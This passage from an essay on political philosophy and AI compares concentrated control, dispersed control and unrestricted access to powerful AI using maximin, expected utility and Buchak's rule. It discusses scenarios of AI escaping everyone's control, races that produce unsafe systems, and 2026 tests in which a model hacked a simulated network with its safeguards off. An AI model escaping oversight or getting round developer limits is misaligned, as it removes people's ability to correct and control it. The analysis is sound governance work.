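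The two views are closer in practice than they seem, because people who depend on one person's goodwill censor themselves even if that person never interferes. The views give clearly different answers only if everyone is certain that the ruler will stay kind. In that case, domination still seems a loss, but it is hard to call it an outcome no one could accept. Many people would choose it over severe poverty, and some over a modest living under a democracy.

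But the parties can choose only an arrangement, not who will rule under it. If each ruler has a 10 per cent chance of being bad, the chance that at least one of ten successive rulers will be bad is about 65 per cent. Cruel rule may also be harder to end than kind rule, because a cruel ruler could use AI to make sure that no kind successor ever follows. Even if the parties believed that rulers would nearly always respect their liberties, Rawls thought there was value in announcing publicly that they did not want those liberties to depend on such calculations.

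### Whether secure power makes people better

All of this assumes that a ruler with unlimited power might well use it badly. In a 2026 debate on the online forum LessWrong, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, Seth Herd argued that such a ruler would probably become a better person. His argument has four main steps:

1. Most people wish others more good than harm.
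2. How people behave, and even their character, depends heavily on their circumstances. Competition for power brings out the worst in them.
3. Every past ruler has faced rivals. Someone with secure control of a superintelligence would have nothing to fear, and an honest adviser who could correct their mistakes.
4. Over time, such a person would therefore become kinder and wiser. They could also make everyone else rich at almost no cost to themselves.

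Herd concluded that the long-term result would probably be good, perhaps close to the best possible. He put the chance of a truly horrible outcome under the people most likely to gain control at 1 to 10 per cent, and stressed that he was very uncertain.

His opponent, who writes as cousin_it, replied that King Leopold II treated Belgians well but ruled the Congolese horrifically, which suggests that a ruler's behaviour depends on how much power the subjects have to object. Herd could reply that Leopold wanted the Congo's wealth, while a ruler with superintelligence would not need anyone's labour. But cousin_it thought that being useless to the powerful was no protection either, and cited the early United States, which did not need the Native Americans. He also doubted that rulers would accept an honest adviser, since they have always preferred people who agree with them. A commenter compared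 the ruler to a three-year-old who has little reason to grow up because they get everything they ask for and never face a challenge.

Herd is right that history offers no close parallel, and fear has surely made some rulers crueller. But his argument applies only once power is secure. A ruler must first win it, and Herd agreed that malevolent people are more common among the powerful than in the general population. He also allowed for a bad transition, and the parties might live and die during it, long before the ruler became wise.

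Even if Herd is right about the most likely outcome, the maximin rule ranks arrangements by their worst outcomes, and he grants that the worst outcome of concentrated control could be horrible. With the utilities used earlier to compare the arrangements, expected utility favours concentrated control if the chance of a bad ruler is below about 9 per cent, and most of Herd's range is below that. Under maximin, a 1 per cent chance is enough to reject it. Herd's own uncertainty helps to justify using maximin, because the parties would be risking their liberties on a guess.

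Herd's estimate also leaves out some outcomes that Rawls would count as unacceptable. Herd counts a future locked into traditional values of some sort, with everyone happy, as "fairly good". But as cousin_it pointed out, a ruler who sincerely wanted to help people might force gay people into conversion therapy or try to remake everyone according to an ideology. Many subjects might approve, but those whose convictions or way of life the ruler suppressed would suffer exactly the loss that Rawls thought no one should risk. The chance of an unacceptable outcome is therefore higher than Herd's figure.

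Herd did not recommend concentrated control as a good arrangement. He and cousin_it agreed that it would be better either not to build AI that obeys whoever controls it or to build AI with good values of its own. Herd mainly claimed that giving everyone AI powerful enough to take over the world would be even more dangerous than concentrating control. If he is right, unrestricted access also risks an unacceptable outcome, and the parties would have to be sure that dispersed control could prevent it.

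## Whether dispersed control has unacceptable outcomes of its own

The maximin rule favours dispersed control only if the worst outcome of dispersed control is better than the worst outcome of concentrated control. In the example of 1,000 people, dispersed control had no bad outcome, which is too optimistic. People who share control over AI might fail to stop a terrorist from using it to kill millions. They might race one another to build stronger systems without testing them, go to war, or lose control of the AI. If any of these could kill everyone, a party who looks only at the worst case might have to prefer a single ruler, even a cruel one.

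### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for a power strong enough to prevent such disasters. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

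Bostrom's example is a nuclear bomb that is easy to make. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, any science student could have destroyed a city, and some people among the billions alive would have done it.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless certain present conditions change. States cannot reliably stop small groups from doing illegal things, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom counted as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population,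 or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom described four ways it could happen. The last column of the table applies them to AI, which he himself did mainly for the second.

| Cause of the disaster | Bostrom's illustration | A version with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | The glass-and-battery bomb | One person uses AI to make a weapon that kills millions |
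| Powerful actors have reason to take terrible risks | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | A state attacks before its rival's AI grows too strong, or a developer launches AI before it is safe |
| Many people each do a little harm | Much more severe global warming | Firms hand one decision after another to AI until nobody can take them back |
| Careful people make a mistake | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Developers agree that a system is safe, and they are wrong |

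Races are a particular problem for dispersed control because they can push people to take risks even when everyone involved wants to be careful. Bostrom imagined that the scientists building the first atomic bomb had found a 1 per cent chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to be sure. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. A company with a small lead in AI could face the same choice between launching an unsafe system and letting a more reckless rival overtake it. Bostrom and colleagues added that developers in a race spend less on safety research, allow less time for testing, and avoid methods of control that use a lot of computing power.

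Bostrom thought that general protection would require both policing good enough to stop almost anyone from preparing an act of mass destruction and a global authority that could make states cooperate. He illustrated the policing with a device that everyone would wear around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI would monitor constantly. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Under his hypothesis, the global authority could be a single superpower that imposes order on everyone else in an emergency. Bostrom and colleagues similarly suggested that it might be better for AI development to give some actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if necessary.

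This is a cautious argument for concentrating power. Bostrom considered the hypothesis an open question, though he thought nobody should be confident that it is false. He did not judge whether surveillance and global government would be worth their dangers overall, and he warned that a world government would be a "single point of failure" if a bad ideology captured it. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and stressed the drawbacks of relying too much on governance.

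### Cyberattacks in 2026

Tests of AI models in 2026 make the first row of the table more plausible. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network, named Zero Energy, whose designers had left no deliberate way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the UK's cyber security centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience.

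Other tests found rapid progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones, but neither model solved any of the challenges in the most difficult category.

The Zero Energy network had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Breaking into a company's network is also far from killing millions of people, though an attack on hospitals or power stations could kill some.

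More importantly for the parties, the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, so the test is a better guide to unrestricted access than to dispersed control. Members of the public use the same model under limits that its developer sets. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to get around those limits, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors users and applies stricter limits to those it considers high-risk. Still, limits that work most of the time may not be enough if one successful attempt could be catastrophic.

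### The example with catastrophes added

Adding these dangers to the example lowers the worst outcome of dispersed control from 40 to 0. The table shows what the maximin rule selects in three versions of the example.

| Version | Concentrated control | Dispersed control | Unrestricted access | Option selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 and no basic liberties | 40 and secure liberties | 0 | Dispersed control |
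| Sharing control can also end in catastrophe | 5 and no basic liberties | 0 | 0 | Concentrated control |
| Every arrangement can end in catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

In the second version, the rule selects concentrated control however unlikely the catastrophe is, even if its chance were one in a million and the ruler were almost certain to be a tyrant. Harsanyi's objection about the traveller who refuses to fly now counts against dispersed control. Supporters of dispersed control cannot use the maximin rule to disregard how small the chance of tyranny is and then appeal to probability to discount a small chance of extinction.

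The result also depends on whether life with 5 and no liberties is better than death. It is better in terms of primary goods, since the dead have none. But some people would rather die than live under a regime that crushed their faith and could never fall. A party who agreed with them would reject concentrated control, but maximin would not settle the choice between dispersed control and unrestricted access, because the worst outcome of each is 0. If a party thought tyranny and death equally bad, all three options would tie.

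The third version is more realistic, because a lone ruler can cause a catastrophe too. If nobody knows how to keep a very capable AI under control, giving one person all the authority will not help. A ruler of the whole world would have no rival to race against, but would also have nobody who could overrule a mistake. Even experts make serious mistakes, as scientists did before an American nuclear test in 1954. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

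A simpler reason to put 0 under concentrated control is that tyrants kill people, and a party behind the veil might turn out to be one of the victims. If the ruler executes only one of the 999 subjects, the worst position is death. Under the maximin rule, this is no better than the death of all 1,000, because only the worst position counts, not how many people are in it. It is therefore hard to describe a tyranny that maximin would rank above dispersed control. The objection leaves the parties with a tie that the rule cannot break, but it does not show that they should choose a ruler.

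### The authority to forbid dangerous uses

Supporters of dispersed control can answer that much of the danger comes from unrestricted access, and that people who share control can forbid weapons design or the release of an untested system.

Involving more people makes a disaster more likely if each can act alone, and less likely if they must agree. Suppose each of ten institutions has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one. If any of them can release it, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. If six of the ten must approve the release, the chance falls to about 1 in 360,000. That figure assumes that they make their mistakes independently, and would be far too optimistic if all ten relied on the same faulty test.

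Bostrom's proposals are compatible with this answer. His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, and to prevent conflicts between states that would devastate civilisation. It does not require the person with that power to decide who may use AI for medicine or which political opinions AI may express. He suggested a surveillance system that works only when several independent parties give permission, and shows each official only the information they legitimately need. He thought such a system might be technically possible, but left open how likely anyone was to achieve it.

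The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to both sides. Many states have helped limit them, and Bostrom partly credited treaties and nonproliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have them and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group does. Yet decades of effort have brought only limited disarmament and the threat of nuclear war remains, even though eliminating all or most of the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars and all sides accepted that the danger was real.

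Shared authority can also prevent people from acting when they must. If an emergency measure needs the consent of all ten institutions and each is independently 90 per cent likely to agree, it has only about a 35 per cent chance of passing. AI could make delay more dangerous by speeding up events. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagined the twentieth century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, which might be too little time for ten institutions even to meet.

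A partial remedy is to make stopping easier than starting. Any one of several institutions could halt a dangerous project, but most of them would have to agree to restart it. Some halts would be needless and would delay useful medicines and other benefits, and a halt within one country would not stop an attack by another. But this arrangement would avoid the worst kind of deadlock without giving anyone sole command.

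These arrangements make a catastrophe much less likely, but a strict maximin rule treats a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe the same as a 1 in 360,000 chance, as long as both could end at 0. The authority to forbid dangerous uses restores the original answer only if it makes catastrophe impossible, or if the parties may ignore sufficiently unlikely outcomes.

### Comparing the next-worst outcomes

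Another possibility is to break the tie with a rule called leximin, short for lexicographic maximin. If the worst outcomes are equally bad, a person compares the second-worst, then the third-worst, until one option is better. Rawls, following the economist Amartya Sen, described a version of this rule for sharing goods among social positions.

The next table shows the wealth of an ordinary person under each arrangement in four circumstances. In the third, someone tries to use AI for a mass attack in a world where the ruler would govern badly. The ruler would stop the attack, as would the institutions that share control.

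| Circumstance | Concentrated control | Dispersed control | Unrestricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler would govern well | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| The ruler would govern badly | 5 | 40 | 60 |
| Someone attempts a mass attack | 5 | 40 | 0 |
| AI escapes everyone's control | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every arrangement has a worst outcome of 0. The second-worst outcome is 5 under concentrated control, 40 under dispersed control and 0 under unrestricted access, so leximin selects dispersed control.

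But the answer changes if we add a circumstance in which the institutions are deadlocked during an attack that a bad ruler would have stopped. Dispersed control then has two outcomes of 0 and concentrated control has only one, so leximin selects concentrated control. If we also add a case in which the ruler insists on launching an unsafe system that other institutions would have blocked, both arrangements have two outcomes of 0. The third-worst outcome is 40 under dispersed control and 5 under concentrated control, so leximin selects dispersed control again. The choice depends on how finely one divides the ways things could go wrong, and leximin gives a far-fetched disaster the same weight as a likely one. The equal-probability assumption had a similar problem, because adding a third category of ruler changed the odds.

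One could instead ignore how many circumstances lead to each outcome and compare only the distinct amounts. Unrestricted access would then rank higher, because its possible amounts are 0 and 60, while dispersed control's are 0 and 40. That would be an absurd reason to let anyone use AI for anything. So leximin does give a definite answer, but the parties should not trust it.

A more modest way to break the tie is to set aside disasters that would happen whatever the parties chose. If AI would escape control under all three arrangements, that possibility gives the parties no reason to prefer one arrangement over another. Without the last row of the table, the ordinary maximin rule selects dispersed control. This approach works for a purely technical failure that no arrangement could prevent, but not for a failure that a race makes more likely, because the parties' choice would then affect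 whether it happened.

### Realistic worst cases

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave a reason to ignore some worst cases. In 2006, he used Rawls's three conditions to defend the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious threat can justify action before scientists are certain about it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, explains the argument with Gardiner's example. One option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you had no idea how likely the bullet was and cared little about the extra $50, you would be foolish to take the first option.

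Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic. He thought climate change passed this test and met Rawls's conditions, because nobody could reliably predict how much damage it would do or when, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world could afford to limit emissions.

This requirement lets the parties take account of good institutions. A catastrophe that happens only if six of ten careful institutions independently make the same mistake is perhaps too unlikely to count. It is much harder to dismiss tyranny under a ruler nobody can check, or a mass attack under unrestricted access, which takes only one person with the means and the will. If those judgements are right, the worst realistic outcome of dispersed control is again 40, and the maximin rule selects dispersed control.

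But these judgements could be wrong. If the institutions regularly raced or reached deadlock, a catastrophe under dispersed control would also be realistic, and the tie would return. Sunstein also found the requirement puzzling, because calling an outcome unrealistic is already a claim about its probability. Gardiner can accept this, because someone may know that a risk is trivial without being able to assign a probability to any of the serious ones. The threshold for a realistic risk is harder to set. If it were 1 in 1,000, two nearly identical risks on either side of it would lead to opposite choices.

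*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the whole approach. It disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about caution, and argues that various practices from navigation match them better. Sunstein is more sympathetic but points out that genetically modified crops, one of Gardiner's examples, now look badly out of date as a case for the maximin rule. People who feel sure that a threat is realistic may think differently 20 years later.

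Dispersed control is also easier to correct, which is a further reason to prefer it. Institutions that share control can give more power to a central authority if the danger turns out to be greater than they thought, whereas a ruler with loyal machines need never give power back. Bostrom would reply that a warning may come too late. A new weapon might leave only hours or days to respond, which is too little time to build a reliable surveillance system. He considered building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but recognised that this would make oppression easier for anyone who later took it over.

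### When the maximin rule suits catastrophic risks

Sunstein has also asked when governments should use the maximin rule at all. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called it a terrible idea for regulation in general, but attractive in four situations:

1. The worst cases are very bad and fairly likely.
2. They are very unlikely, but so bad that avoiding them is worth the cost even after allowing for their low probability.
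3. Very bad outcomes are more likely than moderately bad ones.
4. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

In the first two, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may support the same precautions, so the maximin rule adds little. The third might apply to concentrated control if a ruler who began to abuse power could easily seize more, making mild misrule less likely than total oppression. The fourth is the closest to Rawls. In his later article, Sunstein asked whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and doubted that anyone had a basis for answering.

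Even in the fourth situation, he would not apply the rule automatically. He would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option yields either 10 or −5 and another yields either 15 or −6. Maximin selects the first, but the second is the sensible choice if the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters and the difference between 10 and 15 matters a lot.

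Choosing a ruler to avoid a catastrophe under dispersed control looks like a similar mistake. Life with 5 under a permanent tyranny is at best slightly better than death, and the parties would give up their liberties in every circumstance, including those where dispersed control works well, to secure that small advantage. Sunstein makes the related point that a society that spends everything it has on preventing one catastrophe of unknown probability may have nothing left to deal with a serious danger that is 90 per cent likely.

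When the worst cases are about equally bad, the parties have to consider how likely they are, even if their estimates are poor. With the utilities used earlier, if dispersed control never fails, it is the better choice when concentrated control has more than about a 9 per cent chance of ending in tyranny or catastrophe. That threshold rises to about 14 per cent if dispersed control has a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and to about 27 per cent if it has a 20 per cent chance. Someone who expects shared institutions to fail often can therefore still prefer them, but only if they expect a lone ruler to fail more often.

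## Dispersed control against maximum expected wealth

Parties behind the veil of ignorance could choose the arrangement with the highest expected wealth. They may not need the maximin rule to reject that arrangement, because milder caution would also lead them to reject it if a bad ruler is likely enough. The example of 1,000 people shows how likely that has to be. Let *q* be the chance that a ruler with sole control of AI rules well. Each decision rule has a break-even value of *q*, above which parties using that rule would choose concentrated control over dispersed control.

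### Expected wealth and expected utility

A party who makes the equal-probability assumption expects wealth of 109.9*q* + 15(1 − *q*) under concentrated control. This equals the 40 expected under dispersed control when 94.9*q* = 25, so the break-even value of *q* is about 0.26, which matches the 74 per cent threshold for a bad ruler found earlier.

The ruler's own fortune partly explains why the value is so low. It adds 10 to average wealth however badly the ruler governs, but each party has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of owning it. Someone who knew they would be a subject would want *q* to be at least 0.37.

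Extra wealth usually matters less to people who already have a lot. Suppose its value rises with its logarithm to base 10, so that every tenfold increase in wealth adds 1. Wealth of 5 then has a value of about 0.70, while 40 has 1.60, 100 has 2 and 10,000 has 4. The break-even value follows in three steps:

1. Under a good ruler, the average value is (4 + 999 × 2) ÷ 1,000 = 2.002.
2. Under a bad ruler, it is (4 + 999 × 0.699) ÷ 1,000 = 0.702.
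3. Dispersed control has a value of 1.602. Setting 2.002*q* + 0.702(1 − *q*) equal to this gives 1.3*q* = 0.9, so *q* is about 0.69.

Most people are more cautious than the logarithm implies. Economists measure this caution with an index of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic value. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the index is usually above 1 and that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis set it at 1.4. At 1, doubling a person's wealth halves the value of an extra dollar, and at 1.4 it cuts that value to about 38 per cent of what it was. The break-even value of *q* rises to 0.81 at 1.4, so a party who used that index would refuse a ruler with a 1 in 5 chance of being bad, even without the maximin rule.

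### Buchak's rule

In expected utility theory, a person's caution comes entirely from how much they value each outcome. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argued that it is also rational to give extra weight to worse outcomes. Her example is a person with a dull, stable job, with a utility of 4, who could move to a start-up. The new job has a 20 per cent chance of a utility of 1, a 50 per cent chance of 4, a 29 per cent chance of 6 and a 1 per cent chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so a person who maximises expected utility slightly prefers to move.

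Starting from the worst outcome and adding the possible gains also gives 4.01. The person is sure of at least 1. They have an 80 per cent chance of 3 more, a 30 per cent chance of another 2 and a 1 per cent chance of another 1, so the total is 1 + 2.4 + 0.6 + 0.01. Buchak's rule replaces each probability *p* with a weight *r*(*p*) that depends on the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the weights are 0.64, 0.09 and 0.0001, and the start-up is worth only 3.10, so the person stays put.

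The rule is the same as expected utility if *r*(*p*) = *p*, and the same as maximin if every uncertain gain has a weight of zero. Buchak thought that a wide range of attitudes between these two were reasonable, but not the attitude of someone who never drives anywhere for fear of an accident.

Buchak considered how people choose for strangers to decide which attitude to risk the parties should have. In her example, an acquaintance has hurt their shoulder, and you don't know whether it is a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do little for a spasm but slightly ease a pulled muscle. The acquaintance might reasonably choose heat, but you should choose ice, because you don't know that they would take the risk. Buchak concluded that the parties should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She rejected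 maximin because everyone who could have done better under another arrangement deserves some justification, even though the worse-off deserve a stronger one.

She did not claim that *p*² is the right function, but it serves to illustrate the rule in the example of 1,000 people. With logarithmic value, a party under concentrated control is sure of at least 0.699. They gain another 1.301 if they are a good ruler's subject or the ruler, which has a probability of 0.999*q* + 0.001. They gain 2 more if they are the ruler. Concentrated control is therefore worth

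0.699 + 1.301 × (0.999*q* + 0.001)² + 2 × 0.001².

This equals the 1.602 of dispersed control when the squared bracket is about 0.694, so *q* is about 0.83. The prospect of becoming the ruler barely affects the choice, because the last term is only 0.000002.

| Rule | How value rises with wealth | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wealth | In proportion | 0.26 |
| Buchak's rule, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | In proportion | 0.61 |
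| Expected utility | Logarithmically | 0.69 |
| Expected utility | With a risk-aversion index of 1.4 | 0.81 |
| Buchak's rule, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | Logarithmically | 0.83 |
| Maximin | In any of these ways | None below 1 |

More cautious versions of Buchak's rule come closer to maximin. With logarithmic value, the break-even *q* is 0.89 if *r*(*p*) = *p*³ and 0.96 if *r*(*p*) = *p*¹⁰. Maximin selects dispersed control even if *q* is 0.9999, but it selects concentrated control if *q* is exactly 1, because the worst outcome of concentrated control is then 100.

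If the parties think a ruler is more likely to be bad than good, they should choose dispersed control under every rule in the table except expected wealth. They need maximin to justify that choice only if they are very confident that the ruler would be good, as someone who accepted Seth Herd's estimate would be.

### Adding the value of liberty

These figures give liberty no value beyond its effect on wealth. A bad ruler's subjects have 5 and no basic liberties, but the calculations would be the same if they had 5 and could vote, worship and speak freely. If losing those liberties made their lives as bad as having wealth of 1, the break-even *q* with logarithmic value would rise from 0.69 to 0.80 under expected utility and from 0.83 to 0.89 under Buchak's rule.

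Even a good ruler's subjects cannot remove the ruler. If 40 with secure liberties were worth as much to a party as 100 under a ruler they could not remove, the break-even value for expected utility would be above 0.998, because the party could gain from concentrated control only by being the ruler, which is very unlikely. Not everyone values liberty that highly. With the utilities used in earlier sections, the break-even value is 0.91 under expected utility and 0.95 under Buchak's rule.

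Whether the parties need maximin therefore depends heavily on how they value the outcomes. A party who values liberty highly can reject a fairly trustworthy ruler using expected utility, but one who values liberty only as a means to wealth needs either maximin or poor evidence about the ruler to reach the same conclusion.

Rawls would not weigh liberty against wealth. Buchak left room for this, since her rule concerns distribution and she took no position on whether the parties should guarantee everyone's basic liberties before applying it. If they should, they don't need to calculate a break-even value to reject a ruler who could abolish those liberties.

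### Objections to Buchak's rule

Buchak assumed that the parties know what each arrangement will lead to and are unsure only about who they will be. Under concentrated control, they are also unsure how the ruler will behave. The calculation above combines both kinds of uncertainty in a single list of possibilities. Nebel showed that this method can produce strange choices in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020). The table gives the well-being of two people, Cat and Dan, in two equally likely states of the world. It uses weights equivalent to *r*(*p*) = *p*².

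| Option | State 1: Cat | State 1: Dan | State 2: Cat | State 2: Dan | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32 | 32 | 56 | 24 | 30 |
| E | 24 | 32 | 56 | 32 | 30 |
| F | 52 | 24 | 24 | 52 | 31 |

Someone who does not know whether they are Cat or Dan, or which state they are in, should choose F under Buchak's rule. But if Cat and Dan knew who they were and applied it to their own prospects, both would prefer E to F, by 32 to 31. The rule also ranks C's distribution above F's in either state, again by 32 to 31. Nebel argued that a theory meant to justify choices to each person should not recommend an option that everyone would reject.

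This is a serious problem for the rule but barely changes the break-even value. Nebel also considered two other methods. One evaluates the distribution in each state before accounting for uncertainty about which state is actual, and the other evaluates each person's prospects before comparing people. In the example of 1,000, all three methods give a break-even *q* of about 0.83, because a party is almost certain to be a subject.

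The problem would matter more if a ruler favoured half the population. Under F, chance decides whether Cat or Dan does well. Nebel's option G gives Cat 52 and Dan 24 in both states, as if the ruler were certain to favour Cat's half. Behind the veil, the rule ranks F and G equally, even though only F gives Dan a chance of doing well.

Weithman aimed his objection about class sizes at Buchak's rule. A party who follows maximin avoids the difficulty, because they need to know only how the worst-off would fare. Class sizes are obvious in the example, but Buchak's rule also requires an estimate of *q*. The parties may be able to infer something about *q* from general human psychology, but a ruler's conduct also depends on the culture and institutions of a particular society, which the veil hides. Under a principle that rested on such facts, people should refuse a single ruler only if they lived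 in a society where rulers tend to be bad.

Weithman allowed that Buchak's rule may suit narrower questions, such as how to share out scarce medical resources, where people do need facts about their own society. His objection to the rule is therefore strong if the parties settle control over AI in the original position and weaker if delegates settle it at the constitutional stage.

### A guaranteed share of power

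MacAskill and Moorhouse reached a similar conclusion about real people and countries. They argued that someone who does not know who will come out ahead should value a guaranteed 20 per cent of power above a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Like Bostrom and colleagues' example of power over ten lives, this assumes that each extra share of power is worth less than the one before. If the value of power rose with its square root, a guaranteed 20 per cent would be worth about 45 per cent as much as total power, so the person would prefer to gamble only if their chance of total power were above about 45 per cent.

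The winner of such a contest would have no selfish reason to share afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore counted agreements to share power among the tasks that people cannot put off until superintelligence can help. They applied the same reasoning to power within a country.

They also pointed out that sharing may increase total wealth. Rivals might sabotage one another to gain a larger fraction of the world's resources, while cooperation could help everyone reach an era of great wealth safely. A smaller fraction of that wealth might be more than a country could expect from trying to win. If so, even a country that cared only about expected wealth should share. This is a better argument for people who reject caution, but its strength depends on how much damage the contest would do.

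### An agreement between two powers

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates the case for sharing with a numerical example. The United States and China each have 10 units of resources and an even chance of achieving a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly everything. The winner would have 10,000 units and the loser 1. They could instead agree in advance that each will get 5,000.

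The contest gives each side an even chance of 10,000 units or 1 unit, an average of 5,000.5. The agreement gives each side 5,000 units for certain, so a government that cared only about expected resources would prefer the contest by half a unit. If value is logarithmic, however, 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0, so the contest is worth 2, the same as 100 units for certain. Each side should therefore prefer the agreement, which gives it 50 times that amount.

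The figure of 100 depends on how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, the contest would be worth 1,000 to each side, still far less than 5,000.

If the United States has a probability *p* of winning, the contest is worth a guaranteed 10⁴ᵖ units to it and a guaranteed 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾ units to China. Neither side should accept an agreement that gives it less than its amount. Whatever remains of the 10,000 units is their joint gain from an agreement.

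| Chance that the US wins | Least the US should accept | Least China should accept | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The gain shrinks because the leader has less and less risk to insure against. A country with a 99 per cent chance of winning everything would give up little for certainty, and its rival has almost nothing to offer. The leader should accept an even split only if its chance of winning is below about 92 per cent.

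Both sides also lose, on average, by waiting to see who pulls ahead. Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and next year's news will either raise this to 95 per cent or lower it to 65 per cent, with equal chances. The joint gain is about 8,400 today, but it would be about 3,700 after good news for the United States and 9,600 after bad news, or about 6,600 on average. Forethought showed that waiting lowers the average gain at any odds, because news that widens the gap between the two sides reduces the gain by more than equally likely news that narrows the gap increases it. The leader might still want to wait, but its rival could offer a larger share to persuade it to agree now.

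These calculations treat a government as a single person with one attitude to risk. A leader who cared more about winning than about the country's resources, or who was far too confident, might refuse an agreement that would benefit the citizens.

### Keeping the agreement

An agreement that suits both sides today may not suit the leader later. No higher authority can force the United States or China to share, and the usual penalties for breaking a treaty, such as sanctions and a bad reputation, mean little to a country that is about to control everything. Forethought considered several remedies:

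- The two countries could grow in step and punish each other for small violations. Each would have to be able to see what the other was doing, and no single violation could be decisive.
- They could agree for a limited period and renegotiate, as the signatories of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years. But each might then race to be stronger when the period ended.
- Each could give AI systems the power to retaliate, or to damage its own assets, if it broke the agreement. The other side would need some way to check that those systems worked as promised.
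- They could jointly build an impartial military force under AI systems that enforced the terms.

All of these rely on technology or inspections that nobody has tested at this scale. Forethought was unsure whether such an agreement could work, though more hopeful than not. The joint military force seems especially dangerous, since anyone who took it over would have the concentrated control the agreement was meant to prevent.

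How quickly each side can detect cheating is very important. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers devices built into AI chips that could help enforce an agreement. It suggests that winning may be worth up to about 1.5 times as much to a state as keeping the agreement. At that upper figure, if losing is worth nothing and a country that cheats has a 90 per cent chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.35 and the agreement only 1. If the other side notices early enough to reduce that chance to 60 per cent, cheating is worth 0.9, and the country should keep its word. But if winning were worth twice as much as the agreement, a 60 per cent chance would still make cheating worthwhile. Diminishing value therefore helps the two sides keep an agreement as well as make one.

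Fear of a catastrophe could also restrain rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which it becomes rational for a state to pause work on superintelligence once the risk of catastrophe exceeds a threshold, which depends on the capability gap between the rivals. Above that threshold, a state has reason to stop even without an outside power to compel it.

### People outside the agreement

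An agreement between two governments leaves everyone else unrepresented. In Forethought's example, all 10,000 units go to the United States and China, and the calculation would be the same whether their leaders shared the units with their citizens or kept them. A party behind a global veil of ignorance would probably be a citizen of another country and almost certainly not a head of government. If two rulers each had 5,000 units and everyone else had 5, the worst outcome would be no better than under one ruler.

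Two rulers could still be safer than one. Forethought argued that a single autocrat could impose their values on people who had nowhere else to go, while two systems would let people compare them. Suppose each ruler has an independent 30 per cent chance of being bad. If people could move freely, they would be trapped under a bad ruler only if both were bad, which has a 9 per cent chance. But the two rulers might remove this protection by agreeing to close their borders or return each other's refugees.

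Forethought compared early agreements to choices behind a partial veil of ignorance. It suggested that the more equal the two sides' ignorance, the more their agreement would resemble the one Harsanyi's chooser would pick to maximise everyone's welfare. But "everyone" can include only the people whose interests the negotiators represent. Bringing more countries into the agreement would make it fairer but harder to reach, because each could hold out for better terms.

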